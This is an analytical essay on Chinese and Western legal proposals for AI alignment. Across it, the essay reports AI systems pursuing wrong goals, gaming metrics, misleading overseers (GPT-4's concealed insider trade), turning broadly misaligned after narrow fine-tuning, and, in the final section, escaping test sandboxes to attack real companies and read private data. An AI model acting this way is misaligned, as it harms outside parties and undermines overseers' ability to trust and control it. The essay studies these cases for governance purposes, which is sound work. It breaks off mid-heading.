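Testing whether a model behaves well requires first deciding what good behaviour is. Chinese and Western legal writers have both taken up that question, but they use law differently. Chinese writers mostly ask how law could make companies align their systems with society's values. In the Western programme, called legal alignment, developers would train systems to follow legal rules and to interpret instructions as lawyers do.

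### A hotel booking on race day

Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) gives an example useful for testing both approaches. A user asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race takes place there that day, so the top-rated hotel with a room available charges $1,000. A hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is just as good and much cheaper. The user doesn't say whether they are going to the race.

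| What the agent does | Is it lawful? | Is it what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Books the $1,000 room | Yes | Probably, if the user is going to the race |
| Books the cheaper room in Indianapolis | Yes, though it departs from the instruction | Only if the user does not need to be in Speedway |
| Books a worse room that earns the developer a higher commission | Doubtful, if the agent hides the commission | No |
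| Breaks into the hotel's booking system to lower the price | No | Perhaps, if the user does not care how |

In the first two rows, the agent may misunderstand the user without breaking any law. A more serious problem arises if it has learned the wrong goal. If the developer rewarded it in training whenever a hotel confirmed a booking and the user did not complain, it might have learned to collect confirmations instead of serving users. Its bookings would be lawful and most users would be satisfied, so neither a court nor a content filter would detect a problem. The wrong goal might become apparent only when a user asked the agent to cancel a room and it found reasons not to. Lawful output is therefore weak evidence that a system has the goal its makers intended.

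### A Chinese proposal to regulate from the inside

A recent proposal would make value alignment a central principle of Chinese AI governance. Its author observes that existing rules govern which data a company may use, what content its system must avoid and what the company must register, but hardly address how the system acquires its goals. The author uses "value alignment" to mean that a system should learn to act in line with society's ethical values and the public interest, as well as obey the law.

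The author finds four weaknesses in current governance:

- Ethical principles are broad and have no enforcement behind them. Regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, and they rely on companies' own declarations.
- Each rule covers one technology or problem, so an autonomous agent that works in many fields may fit none of them.
- Companies tend to treat ethics as a list of boxes to tick. Chinese companies also publish less research on safety and alignment than Western ones.
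- Companies and regulators handle filings and security assessments in private, which gives the public little reason to trust the results.

Regulators could require an alignment assessment before release and make companies explain in their filings how a system's objectives fit legal and ethical norms. Frontier developers might submit regular alignment reports to a commission whose technical staff could inspect their systems. If an automated decision harmed someone, the provider would have to prove that the decision was based on permitted factors. Shenzhen is already drafting a municipal standard on value alignment for pre-trained models.

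The author would also rewrite ethics codes to specify which values engineers should aim for and how to check the result, for example by simulating a system's worst behaviour. Companies would put every model above a certain capability through a fixed set of alignment tests, publish the rules they train it to follow, and let outsiders audit it.

These measures would improve on a content check for the hotel agent, which shows only that the agent does not produce forbidden text. An alignment report would have to include what the developer rewarded, and an inspector might notice that a confirmed booking is a poor measure of a satisfied customer. But the inspector still could not read the agent's goal from its source code, because the goal depends on what the agent learned. Alignment would not fix the second weakness either, since somebody would still have to decide which regulator checks an agent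 that works in many fields.

### Technical obstacles to a legal duty

The author concedes that nobody has a complete method for alignment. Developers mainly use two methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic developed, an AI model judges answers against a list of written principles. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and it passes on the raters' biases. It also favours answers that look good at the time over those that serve people in the long run. Written principles need fewer raters, but the model has to interpret them.

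Neither method reliably prevents misspecified objectives or goal misgeneralisation, and a system may also pretend to comply during training. The author adds that countries and organisations define ethical AI differently, and that most evaluations still depend on human judgement.

This makes a legal duty of alignment difficult to enforce, because a regulator cannot reliably certify something that experts cannot reliably measure. A certificate might also become outdated quickly. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers from Truthful AI, University College London and other institutions took a model that seemed well aligned and trained it on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws that it did not disclose. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave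 people. A certificate should therefore cover only the version that the regulator examined. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill can produce a version that nobody has examined.

The author expects all these problems to become harder with artificial general intelligence. People cannot give useful feedback on work they can no longer judge, and a misaligned system might become able to override human control. Countries may also hesitate to cooperate because each fears falling behind, and no clear crisis has yet forced them to. The proposal includes certification before release but does not specify how much evidence a company would need to show that a system more capable than its examiners is safe.

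### Combining people's values

Even a perfect training method would need a set of values to train toward. People disagree about values, are often unsure about their own, and change their minds over time. Combining their views is also a mathematical problem.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. It could say yes (A), say no (B) or decline to advise (C). Three raters rank these answers:

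| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever answer the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another. The standard formula for turning these comparisons into scores gives all three answers the same score. Training on those scores then doesn't favor any of the answers, and it gives the chatbot no information about why the raters disagreed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

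The proposal is to agree on a few values that nearly everyone shares, such as not causing physical harm, and leave disputed questions to personal choice or democratic decision. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model. This group was more representative than a few engineers, but it excluded the model's users in other countries.

### Wang Shao's drunk passenger

In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, Wang Shao (2026) also looks for a minimum that people can agree on. He teaches at Tongji University's School of Marxism and published the article in a philosophy journal, but much of it concerns traffic and criminal law. "Alignment" in his title means making ethical governance and law work together, which he distinguishes from making AI fit human values.

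His example is a man who drinks heavily at dinner. A friend takes him to his self-driving car, where he starts the system and falls asleep in the driver's seat. The police stop the car and find him well over the limit. Chinese law punishes driving a motor vehicle while drunk, but it is unclear whether this man was driving. If he had slept in the back while a sober friend operated the system, perhaps nobody would have been both drunk and driving.

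Ethics does not settle the matter either. If the car can detect alcohol and sets off anyway, it seems to help him break the law. If it refuses to move, a sober relative may be unable to use it to take him home, because the car can't tell a relative from a thief.

Wang recommends *minimalism*, which means that a system needs only to avoid clearly unsafe outcomes. People find it easier to agree on what they do not want than on the best values. He applies the idea at three stages:

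- **Design.** Manufacturers that meet national safety standards would not be liable for negligence, though they would have to recall cars with defects they discovered later. The car would avoid starting for a drunk driver and would alert an emergency contact.
- **Supervision.** Law would set the limits and ethics would supply more flexible standards. If a system's unlawful behaviour led to drunk driving, it would leave the market until a new version passed an ethical test that included the law.
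- **Liability.** Penalties would be no harsher than necessary. A drunk passenger who caused no accident might do community service.

The design rule shows how following a law can defeat its purpose. Legislators banned drunk driving because drunk people drive badly. If a car needs no human driver, taking a drunk, sleeping passenger home may be the safest thing it can do. If it refuses, the passenger may find a more dangerous way to get home.

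His proposal for cases where existing law does not identify a driver is more troubling. He would let the authorities treat the people involved as drivers if starting the car broke the minimum ethical standard and caused or could have caused harm. They could then face criminal charges. But Article 3 of China's Criminal Law allows punishment only for conduct that the law expressly makes a crime, so a flexible ethical standard is not enough to punish them. The legislature would have to change the definition of driving.

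### Law as a source of alignment

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, start from a different complaint. The seventeen authors, who include lawyers and computer scientists, object that companies write the rules for their own models with little public input. Law already contains rules that people made through public institutions and tested in real disputes. They describe three ways to use it:

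- **The content of law.** A system would follow the rules that would bind a person in its position. A coding agent building a website would check the licence before copying a photograph.
- **Legal interpretation.** A system would handle unclear instructions as a careful judge handles an unclear statute. If its developer had told it to "respect privacy" and a user asked it to unmask anonymous accounts, it would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction.
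- **Legal structures.** A system would borrow arrangements that let people trust those who act for them. A financial assistant would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask its user when in doubt.

Kolt and colleagues want this in addition to company regulation. It would not release developers from liability or require anyone to treat AI as a legal person.

Boeglin, one of the seventeen, compares law's usual role in alignment to an umpire calling fouls, and would also use law as a coach that shows a system how to behave. Boeglin applies this to the hotel booking. Rules on authority would keep the agent from booking without permission. A duty of loyalty would require it to serve the user rather than earn the developer a commission. Methods of interpretation would help it weigh the instruction against the user's past bookings and normal commercial practice. Criminal law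 would rule out blackmailing the hotelier, even if the user did not mind.

The coach is most useful for the agent tempted by a commission, because courts have dealt with disloyal agents for centuries and a model can learn from their published reasons. It helps less with choosing between Speedway and Indianapolis, because precedent can't show whether this user likes motor racing. The agent would often have to ask. Boeglin notes that ChatGPT already asks before important actions, but expects that asking will not always be possible.

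An AI system can recognize a rule and still break it, as GPT-4's insider trade in Apollo Research's test illustrates. Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems might have to adopt what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, accepting law as a standard for their own conduct instead of merely avoiding punishment. This is difficult to test because a system that accepts the law and one that obeys only while monitored may behave identically until the monitoring stops.

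### Limits of law and superintelligence

Kolt and colleagues call law a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. A self-driving car that always obeyed the speed limit would not speed to get a dying passenger to hospital, although most people would expect a human driver to. In other cases law is too lenient, because legislators did not write it for billions of agents acting at once. Training systems to score well on tests of legal compliance might also teach them to break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

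Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system would not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they recognise that a system free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. They mention international human rights as a possible guide.

They give three reasons for hope about superintelligence. Law has managed to govern multinational companies and large bureaucracies, legal data and methods may become more useful as AI improves, and advanced systems could help make legal alignment work. They call these hopeful predictions.

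The comparison with companies is the weakest of the three, because a superintelligence might operate without people who could refuse an order, testify in court or go to prison. Skill in legal reasoning can also help people evade the law as well as obey it, and the tax lawyers who best understand a statute's purpose are often the ones who can find a way around it.

Kolt and colleagues are more worried about AI that helps make law. AI systems can already help draft statutes, interpret them and write judgments. If they do much of this work, they will in effect be writing the laws they are subject to, without legitimate authority. People may also stop accepting laws that did not come from a human process or that nobody can explain to them. One response is to reserve important legal decisions for people, but this protects little if those people routinely approve whatever an AI drafts.

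Sun and Wang, who work in the humanities, describe a related danger they call *reverse value alignment*, in which people trust a system that only appears to share their values, then rely on its judgement, and finally adopt its way of thinking. This would weaken one of the main attractions of legal alignment, that its target stays up to date as society changes its laws. If AI changes what people value, new laws may reflect AI's influence, and later systems will learn from those laws.

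Sun and Wang respond by treating people and AI as two subjects in balance, while limiting each system's lifetime, abilities, resources and influence. A regulator could impose the same limits even if it regarded AI as a tool. Not all Chinese jurists accept the idea of balance. In *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, Cheng and Gong of Zhejiang University's law school see a new kind of intelligent entity emerging in opposition to humanity as a species, and they start from human needs and values.

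### Core socialist values as a target

China already sets a target for value alignment in Article 4 of its 2023 Interim Measures, which requires those who provide or use generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. The Communist Party lists twelve of them: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Article 4 also bans pornography and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

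A word like "harmony" gives developers little guidance, so the tests matter more. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and answer at least 95 per cent of a sample of acceptable ones. The acceptable questions included some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company could not comply by making its model refuse every question about politics. The agent in the hotel booking example would pass such tests whichever room it chose, and so would an agent whose only goal was to get confirmations.

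Chinese courts also use the core socialist values. In 2017 a villager climbed a bayberry tree near Guangzhou to pick fruit, fell and died. The villager's family sued the village committee, and a court ordered it to pay about 45,000 yuan. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award on appeal in 2018. It later reopened the case and reversed the result in January 2020, finding that the committee had not breached its duty of care and that the villager had caused the accident. The Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model case for core socialist values. Because the case concerned ordinary ideas about personal responsibility and public manners, it shows that the phrase is not always a cover for censorship.

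The values may now reach judges through software. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) quotes a promise of "a correct political orientation, public opinion guidance, and value alignment" from marketing material for Faxin, a legal language model that uses the content checks of the People's Court Press. Listed with the other two phrases, "value alignment" seems to mean agreement with the official line. If a judge adopts reasoning from such a model, the losing party can challenge the reasons in the judgment but may never learn what the developer trained the model to favor.

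### Political control and other people's choices

Critics call this use of alignment political control because the state chooses the values and decides what violates them, and people who disagree cannot freely campaign for a change. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which does not obviously protect users from any harm. Angela Zhang (2024) also criticizes China's approach, but on different grounds. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that measures such as those on generative AI offer the Chinese public little protection and do more to help the industry, by giving it information and coordinating those involved. If she is right, the duty is a poor model for aligning AI with the public interest, whatever its political purpose.

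The usual reply is that somebody chose every alignment target. Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and no electorate approved either choice. Sun and Wang argue that values differ between countries and peoples, so pursuing one uniform set can lead only to hegemony. Their argument applies equally to an American company with users around the world and to a state that prescribes one set of values for 1.4 billion people.

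The reply shows that no target is neutral, but not that all targets are equally acceptable. A target is more acceptable if people can read it, criticise it in public, choose a product with a different one, and take part in changing it. Anthropic's constitution does reasonably well on the first three and badly on the last. The twelve Chinese values are public, but users cannot see each company's list of questions to refuse, and no chatbot can lawfully offer the Chinese public a different political outlook. The critics are therefore right to criticise how China sets and enforces its target, though few people would object to values such as integrity or friendship.

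Wang Shao's minimalism has the same problem. He begins with outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, then adopts "mainstream values" as the benchmark, citing the Interim Measures and two other regulations. But people can agree that a car should not hit pedestrians without agreeing about patriotism. He concedes that a minimum consensus may hide some people's interests and that legislation cannot simply impose one system of values on AI. These concessions are in tension with his choice of an official benchmark.

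Legal alignment has the same problem. Kolt and colleagues base law's authority mainly on democratic lawmaking, but a system told to follow local law in China would also have to follow the Interim Measures. They leave open which country's law should apply when the developer, the server, the user and the people affected are in different places. If a student in Brazil uses a Chinese model that runs on a server in Germany, the choice of law could determine whether the model discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Human rights could serve as a minimum standard everywhere, since the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information. Someone would still have to decide when human rights override local law, and in practice that might be the company whose discretion legal alignment was supposed to reduce.

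Training a model to pretend that it knows nothing about a politically restricted subject creates a safety problem, even for a government that is determined to keep the restriction. It rewards the model for misreporting its own knowledge, and the model could begin to misreport other things, including what it did during a test. Regulators who want to rely on a model's answers about itself therefore have reason to require developers to train models to refuse openly instead.

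## Jurists who reject risk as the starting point

The official frameworks and the drafts by both groups of scholars start from dangers and set out measures to prevent them. At a forum on legal philosophy in Hong Kong in October 2025, Sun Xiaoxia, who heads an institute for digital law at Zhejiang University, argued that an AI law should have a different starting point. He thinks the public treats very different dangers as one large threat, and that legislators who work from a list of dangers may lose sight of what the technology can and can't do.

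### Capability, judgement and task

Sun splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. *Neng* (能) is capability, meaning what a system can do, how fast and how well. *Zhi* (智) is judgement, which includes understanding, reasoning, explaining and correcting one's own mistakes. Sun supports the distinction with a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside may find his answers fluent, but he understands none of them.

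Sun argues that many of today's systems have the same weakness. They act quickly and write well, so people overestimate their understanding and give them work in hospitals, courts and government offices. He thinks much of the danger comes from this combination of high capability and low judgement. He considers a system that talks impressively but can't do the job less dangerous.

Danger also depends on the task (事, *shi*). Poor judgement matters far more in a program that diagnoses cancer than in one that recommends films, so the law should match capability, judgement and task. Since nobody can observe a machine's judgement directly, Sun would infer it from four abilities: reasoning, explaining an answer, applying knowledge in a new setting, and recognising when an answer may be wrong.

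Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in lung scans. It finds 95 of every 100 tumours at the hospital where engineers trained it, but only 70 at a second hospital with a different scanner, where it reports the same confidence. The software is capable, but its ability doesn't transfer well and its confidence doesn't reflect its limits. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues described a similar problem with software that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It often did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. It could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and this was a useful clue because pneumonia was much more common in one of them.

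If the second hospital uses the lung software only to set the order in which a doctor reads scans, a mistake causes a delay. If the hospital lets the software send patients home, 30 of every 100 tumours go untreated. Under Sun's approach, the law would treat these uses differently even though the software is the same.

He also says that a less capable system can be acceptable in medicine if it gives good explanations and has clear limits. Such a program might find 85 of 100 tumours, show the doctor what it detected and reject scans from unfamiliar machines. The second hospital should clearly prefer this program, but a patient at the first hospital might not, because the other program misses only 5 tumours there instead of 15. An explanation is valuable mainly if it helps a doctor catch mistakes, and a regulator would have to measure whether it does.

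### Four stages and four kinds of field

Sun expects capability and judgement to develop at different speeds. He adapts a model of how people acquire skills, by the American scholars Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, into four stages:

- Stage 0: both are weak.
- Stage 1: capability moves ahead.
- Stage 2: judgement begins to catch up.
- Stage 3: the two merge.

The lung software is at stage 1. If its engineers taught it to recognise an unfamiliar scanner and call a doctor, it would be moving into stage 2. Sun presents the comparison with human learning only as an analogy.

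The stages address a timing problem that also worries Western lawyers. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany observes that legislators who act too early may discourage discovery, while those who wait may allow harm and create billionaires able to capture the regulators. Rules that changed as a system matured would partly avoid this choice. But Sun doesn't say which rules belong to which stage, or what result would move a system to the next stage. A general-purpose model might also be at stage 3 when it writes software and at stage 1 when it reads X-rays.

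His proposals for particular fields are more definite:

| Kind of field | Examples | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Courts, education | Human judgement comes before efficiency |
| Life and safety | Medicine, driving, the military | Capability and judgement must both meet safety standards |
| Competing interests | Finance, public administration | Fairness, audits and proper procedure come before efficiency |
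| Content and efficiency | Media, industry | Efficiency may come first, within limits on copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

The lung software would face strict liability and real-time monitoring, because it belongs to the second kind.

Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by their use and its effect on people's rights rather than by capability. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models is a rough measure of capability. His own four kinds of field are also uses, and one general model may serve all of them, or have no task at all during training. The imaginary model in Hangzhou tried to copy itself in a laboratory before anyone had given it a task, so asking whether it suited its task would not have revealed the danger.

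The theory still requires someone to estimate risk, because Sun would permit experiments in low-risk settings and require more testing, audits and supervision in high-risk ones.

### The probability of everything going wrong

According to Sun, many fears about AI tend towards a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. For example, a stranger can't be more likely to be a banker who plays the violin than to be a banker. Sun thinks people expect bias, unemployment, privacy leaks, unclear responsibility and superintelligence to arrive together, though all of them happening is much less likely than any one of them happening.

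The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is low. If five independent dangers each have a probability of 20 per cent, the probability that all five happen is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03 per cent. But the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent.

Another problem is that bias, privacy leaks and unclear responsibility already exist, and some people have already lost work to AI. If these four of the five listed risks are certain, the probability of all five is the probability of the fifth, dangerous superintelligence, which the argument does not show to be small.

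The dangers may also have common causes. A system that can do most office work is probably better able to evade its supervisors than a spam filter is, so unemployment and loss of control may both become more likely as systems become more capable.

Sun's warning to regulators is sound without the fallacy. If officials assumed that every product carried every danger, the maker of a music recommendation program would have to test whether the program copied itself to other computers. That is a reason to assess each danger separately, including those that seem remote.

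### Better judgement and the wrong goal

In Sun's account, a capable system becomes safer as its judgement catches up with its abilities. This is plausible for the lung software and true of some older examples of misalignment, because current language models are much less likely than a simple program to take a request absurdly literally.

Alignment researchers object that a system can understand people very well and still pursue a goal those people did not intend. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its waiting list and rewards it for reducing the number of patients who have waited more than three months. An agent with poor judgement deletes names, and the staff notice within a day. One with better judgement predicts that they would notice, so it identifies patients who rarely complain, offers them appointments they are unlikely to be able to attend, and removes them for failing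 to reply.

This second agent reasons well and can justify each removal under the hospital's rules. It can use the same method in another hospital, and it corrects itself when a patient objects. It would therefore show all four of Sun's signs of judgement. It is also more dangerous than the first agent because it understands the hospital better.

He could reply that he describes the dangerous systems as lacking normative constraints as well as judgement, and that he includes value alignment among the things the law may require. If good judgement includes caring whether patients receive treatment, the agent fails. But none of the four signs measures this. Regulators would need a fifth sign for the system's goals, and it would be the hardest to test because a capable system might mislead its examiners, as GPT-4 misled its manager about the insider trade. Inspectors should therefore compare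 a system's explanations with records of what it did.

### Acceleration as a political order

Sun rejects both the American policy of putting innovation first and European caution. Another speaker at the Hong Kong forum, Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined the ideas he sees behind the American policy. In *加速主義：數字時代的「華盛頓共識2.0」？* ("Accelerationism: A 'Washington Consensus 2.0' for the Digital Age?"), Ji (2026) divides people who believe machines may equal or surpass humans into normativists, who would strictly regulate AI research, and accelerationists, who would promote it. He leaves the normativists aside because so much has already been written about them.

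Ji traces accelerationism to the British philosopher Nick Land, who argued in the 1990s that technology and capitalism drive each other forward until existing institutions collapse. Land later adopted ideas from Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer and blogger who wants a state run like a company, with a chief executive in place of democratic government. Unhappy citizens would have no vote, but they could leave for a competing state. After ChatGPT appeared, a more optimistic movement called effective accelerationism urged the fastest possible development of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 became its best-known text.

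Ji writes that accelerationism entered the White House in January 2025. He points to the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk proposed and which aimed to shrink the federal bureaucracy. He also cites a House bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Vice-President Vance's admiration for Yarvin. Ji asks whether an alliance of technology companies and state power will succeed the original Washington Consensus, a set of free-market policies that American officials and international lenders urged on indebted countries around 1990.

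This is a useful warning for alignment researchers, who often discuss whether people will control AI and less often which people. An AI system that perfectly obeyed one company's chief executive would be under human control but could still end democratic government.

The evidence that these philosophers shaped policy is weaker. A government may want uniform national rules for reasons unrelated to Land's ideas, and Ling and Ma attribute the ten-year ban to a desire for such rules. They report that members of both parties and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Ji himself notes in a footnote that American officials grew uneasy and began to intervene after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find flaws in software.

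Ji's two camps also fail to account for many of the most influential people. Musk, whom Ji lists as a supporter of effective accelerationism, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Dario Amodei, whom Ji counts among the technology oligarchs, runs a company that builds AI models quickly and warns that they could be catastrophic. Chen Yun (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital Governance in the Age of AI"), draws a similar line between effective accelerationism and "superalignment", but hopes to move past stories of both utopia and doom.

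### Parent, night-watchman or companion

Ling and Ma see much less change in US federal policy than Ji does. Writing in 2025, before some of the measures Ji cites, they found that President Trump's orders had hardly altered the basic rules. They call the American state a night-watchman, which keeps order and steps in mainly after something has gone wrong. Existing agencies apply existing laws, and states and cities fill some of the gaps. In Europe, by contrast, the state acts like a protective parent who sets strict rules in advance.

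The third model takes its name from companionate marriage. A companion state gives companies money, guidance and room to experiment, but watches them closely. Ling and Ma argue that in both China and Britain, a central government steers AI through existing agencies, makes binding rules for particular technologies and uses local trials to learn what works. They stress that the partners are not equal, since the state can still punish the company.

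The comparison is most convincing as an explanation of why governments differ. The EU needs a detailed law shared by all its member states because they hold much of the power. China and Britain are unitary states, so their central governments can act without one. Ling and Ma say they will not judge which model is best, but by the end they present the companion as a way to avoid the drawbacks of the other two.

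Ling and Ma's own material on courts makes China and Britain look less alike. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ling and Ma describe Chinese courts as usually deferring to regulators and helping to carry out their policies. An outsider has a better chance in Britain than in China of challenging a regulator that has become too friendly with a company.

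Close ties between regulators and developers could help with dangerous AI if regulators saw test results early and had the skill to interpret them. Ling and Ma rightly stress that skill. But they also report that the Chinese government may tolerate lax enforcement while a favoured technology grows, then tighten it later. Tightening later works for robot taxis, which a city can take off the road, but not for models that anyone can download.

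### Who benefits from talk of existential risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong (2025) asks why governments keep competing if AI really threatens everyone's survival. Dong answers that countries also compete to define the risk. American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics, where it can use its experience of regulation. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

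Dong applies the same suspicion to companies and professions. In Dong's view, OpenAI and Anthropic stress problems that suit their own research, economists warn about jobs, and philosophers warn about moral dangers. The same argument could apply to jurists, who find gaps in the law.

A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Fire insurers profit from the fear of fire, for example, but fire is still a real danger. Dong accepts that calling a risk constructed doesn't deny that it is real, and still wants technical research and contingency plans. Dong is less careful in claiming that people first construct stories about risk and then deduce the technical threats. OpenAI's researchers observed the boat going in circles in CoastRunners and did not invent this behavior to support a story about alignment.

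The description of the United States was also becoming outdated. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Dong describes a country that uses fear of AI to gain influence, whereas Ji describes one that has abandoned caution. Each account fits some Americans, but a Chinese negotiator could not learn from either what the United States as a whole believes.

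Many Western critics share the suspicion of motives. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. By Dong's reasoning, LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave away its models and strict rules might have prevented that. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had objected to the pause letter because, they said, it distracted people from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. They wanted more regulation of those companies.

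In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophic AI risk distracts people from present harms. They ran experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not test how legislators divide their time, which is more limited than the public's concern.

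In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should do less, because new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, provoke wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. Liu Yanhong made a related complaint in 2019 about Chinese jurists who devised laws for imaginary machines. Dickinson's objection is strong against a permit that every small developer needs, but weaker against duties that apply only above a very high level of computing power, because those fall mainly on the established companies.

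The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the view closest to Sun Xiaoxia's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that danger depends on how much power people give a system, and that one with poor judgement would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. They recognise that a system might behave well only until it has power, but they treat this as an engineering problem to be solved in development and use. Much depends on solving it, as the hospital agent shows, because that agent's early work would have looked like a success.

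### A Fudan report on superintelligence

Some Chinese scholars think lists of risks leave out the most serious danger. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether humanity can keep overall control of a superintelligence. They also expect goal misalignment to become a greater concern as systems gain general abilities and choose their own methods. Most of the report is philosophy, but its advisers include Zhang Ping, a Peking University professor who considers liability for superintelligent systems an urgent problem.

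Risk managers usually identify a danger, estimate its probability and severity, and then choose safeguards. Yang and colleagues argue that this method fails for superintelligence because such a system would be a break with earlier AI and no longer merely a tool. If they are right about the break, Sun's stages have a problem too, since a system might skip the stage at which regulators planned to tighten the rules.

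These jurists call the new dangers "spherical", a term they take from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spaces such as the bond between a mother and her child. A spherical danger grows within a relationship and changes the person in it. Their example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and took his own life two months later, after which his father sued Google.

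The case supports the claim that harm can develop through a relationship, but it involved an ordinary chatbot, not a superintelligence. It also doesn't show that such risks can't be measured, since a company can test how often its chatbot encourages a user's delusions or fails to direct a suicidal user to help, and regulators can compare the results.

In the report, Yang and colleagues use "existential" more broadly than most Western writers on extreme risk do. They mean mainly that AI may transform how people live and what they are, whereas Western researchers usually mean extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. The two meanings overlap when people lose control over their collective decisions. But a society could also change profoundly because its members wanted it to, and that change would not necessarily be existential in the Western sense.

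The report's remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and AI. Software would monitor ethical conflicts, suspend those it could not resolve and refer them to people for a final decision. An "Ethicist AI" would help put this into practice. Yet a table in the same report groups value alignment with privacy as a problem that engineering can solve and that is unlikely to cause a social crisis. That classification is hard to reconcile with the worry about losing control, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not honour the contract. Salib and Goldstein try to give an AI a reason to keep its bargains, whereas Yang and colleagues rely on suspending disputes until people decide them, which protects nobody unless the superintelligence waits.

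## One test-escape incident analysed in both ways

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that its Claude models had also entered outside systems. Anthropic published a long analysis of the models' behaviour, so its cases can be examined both as an alignment problem and as a matter of Chinese law.

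### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents. Each began as a common security exercise, built by the outside testing firm Irregular, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do.

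Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user data | The company's system stopped responding |
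| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its processing budget |

The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software.

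In August, Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment without entering anyone else's system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute blamed Frontier's settings and said the company had offered no evidence for its claims. Without a published record, outsiders cannot tell whether the model overcame a barrier or used an opening that Frontier had left.

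### Why Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned

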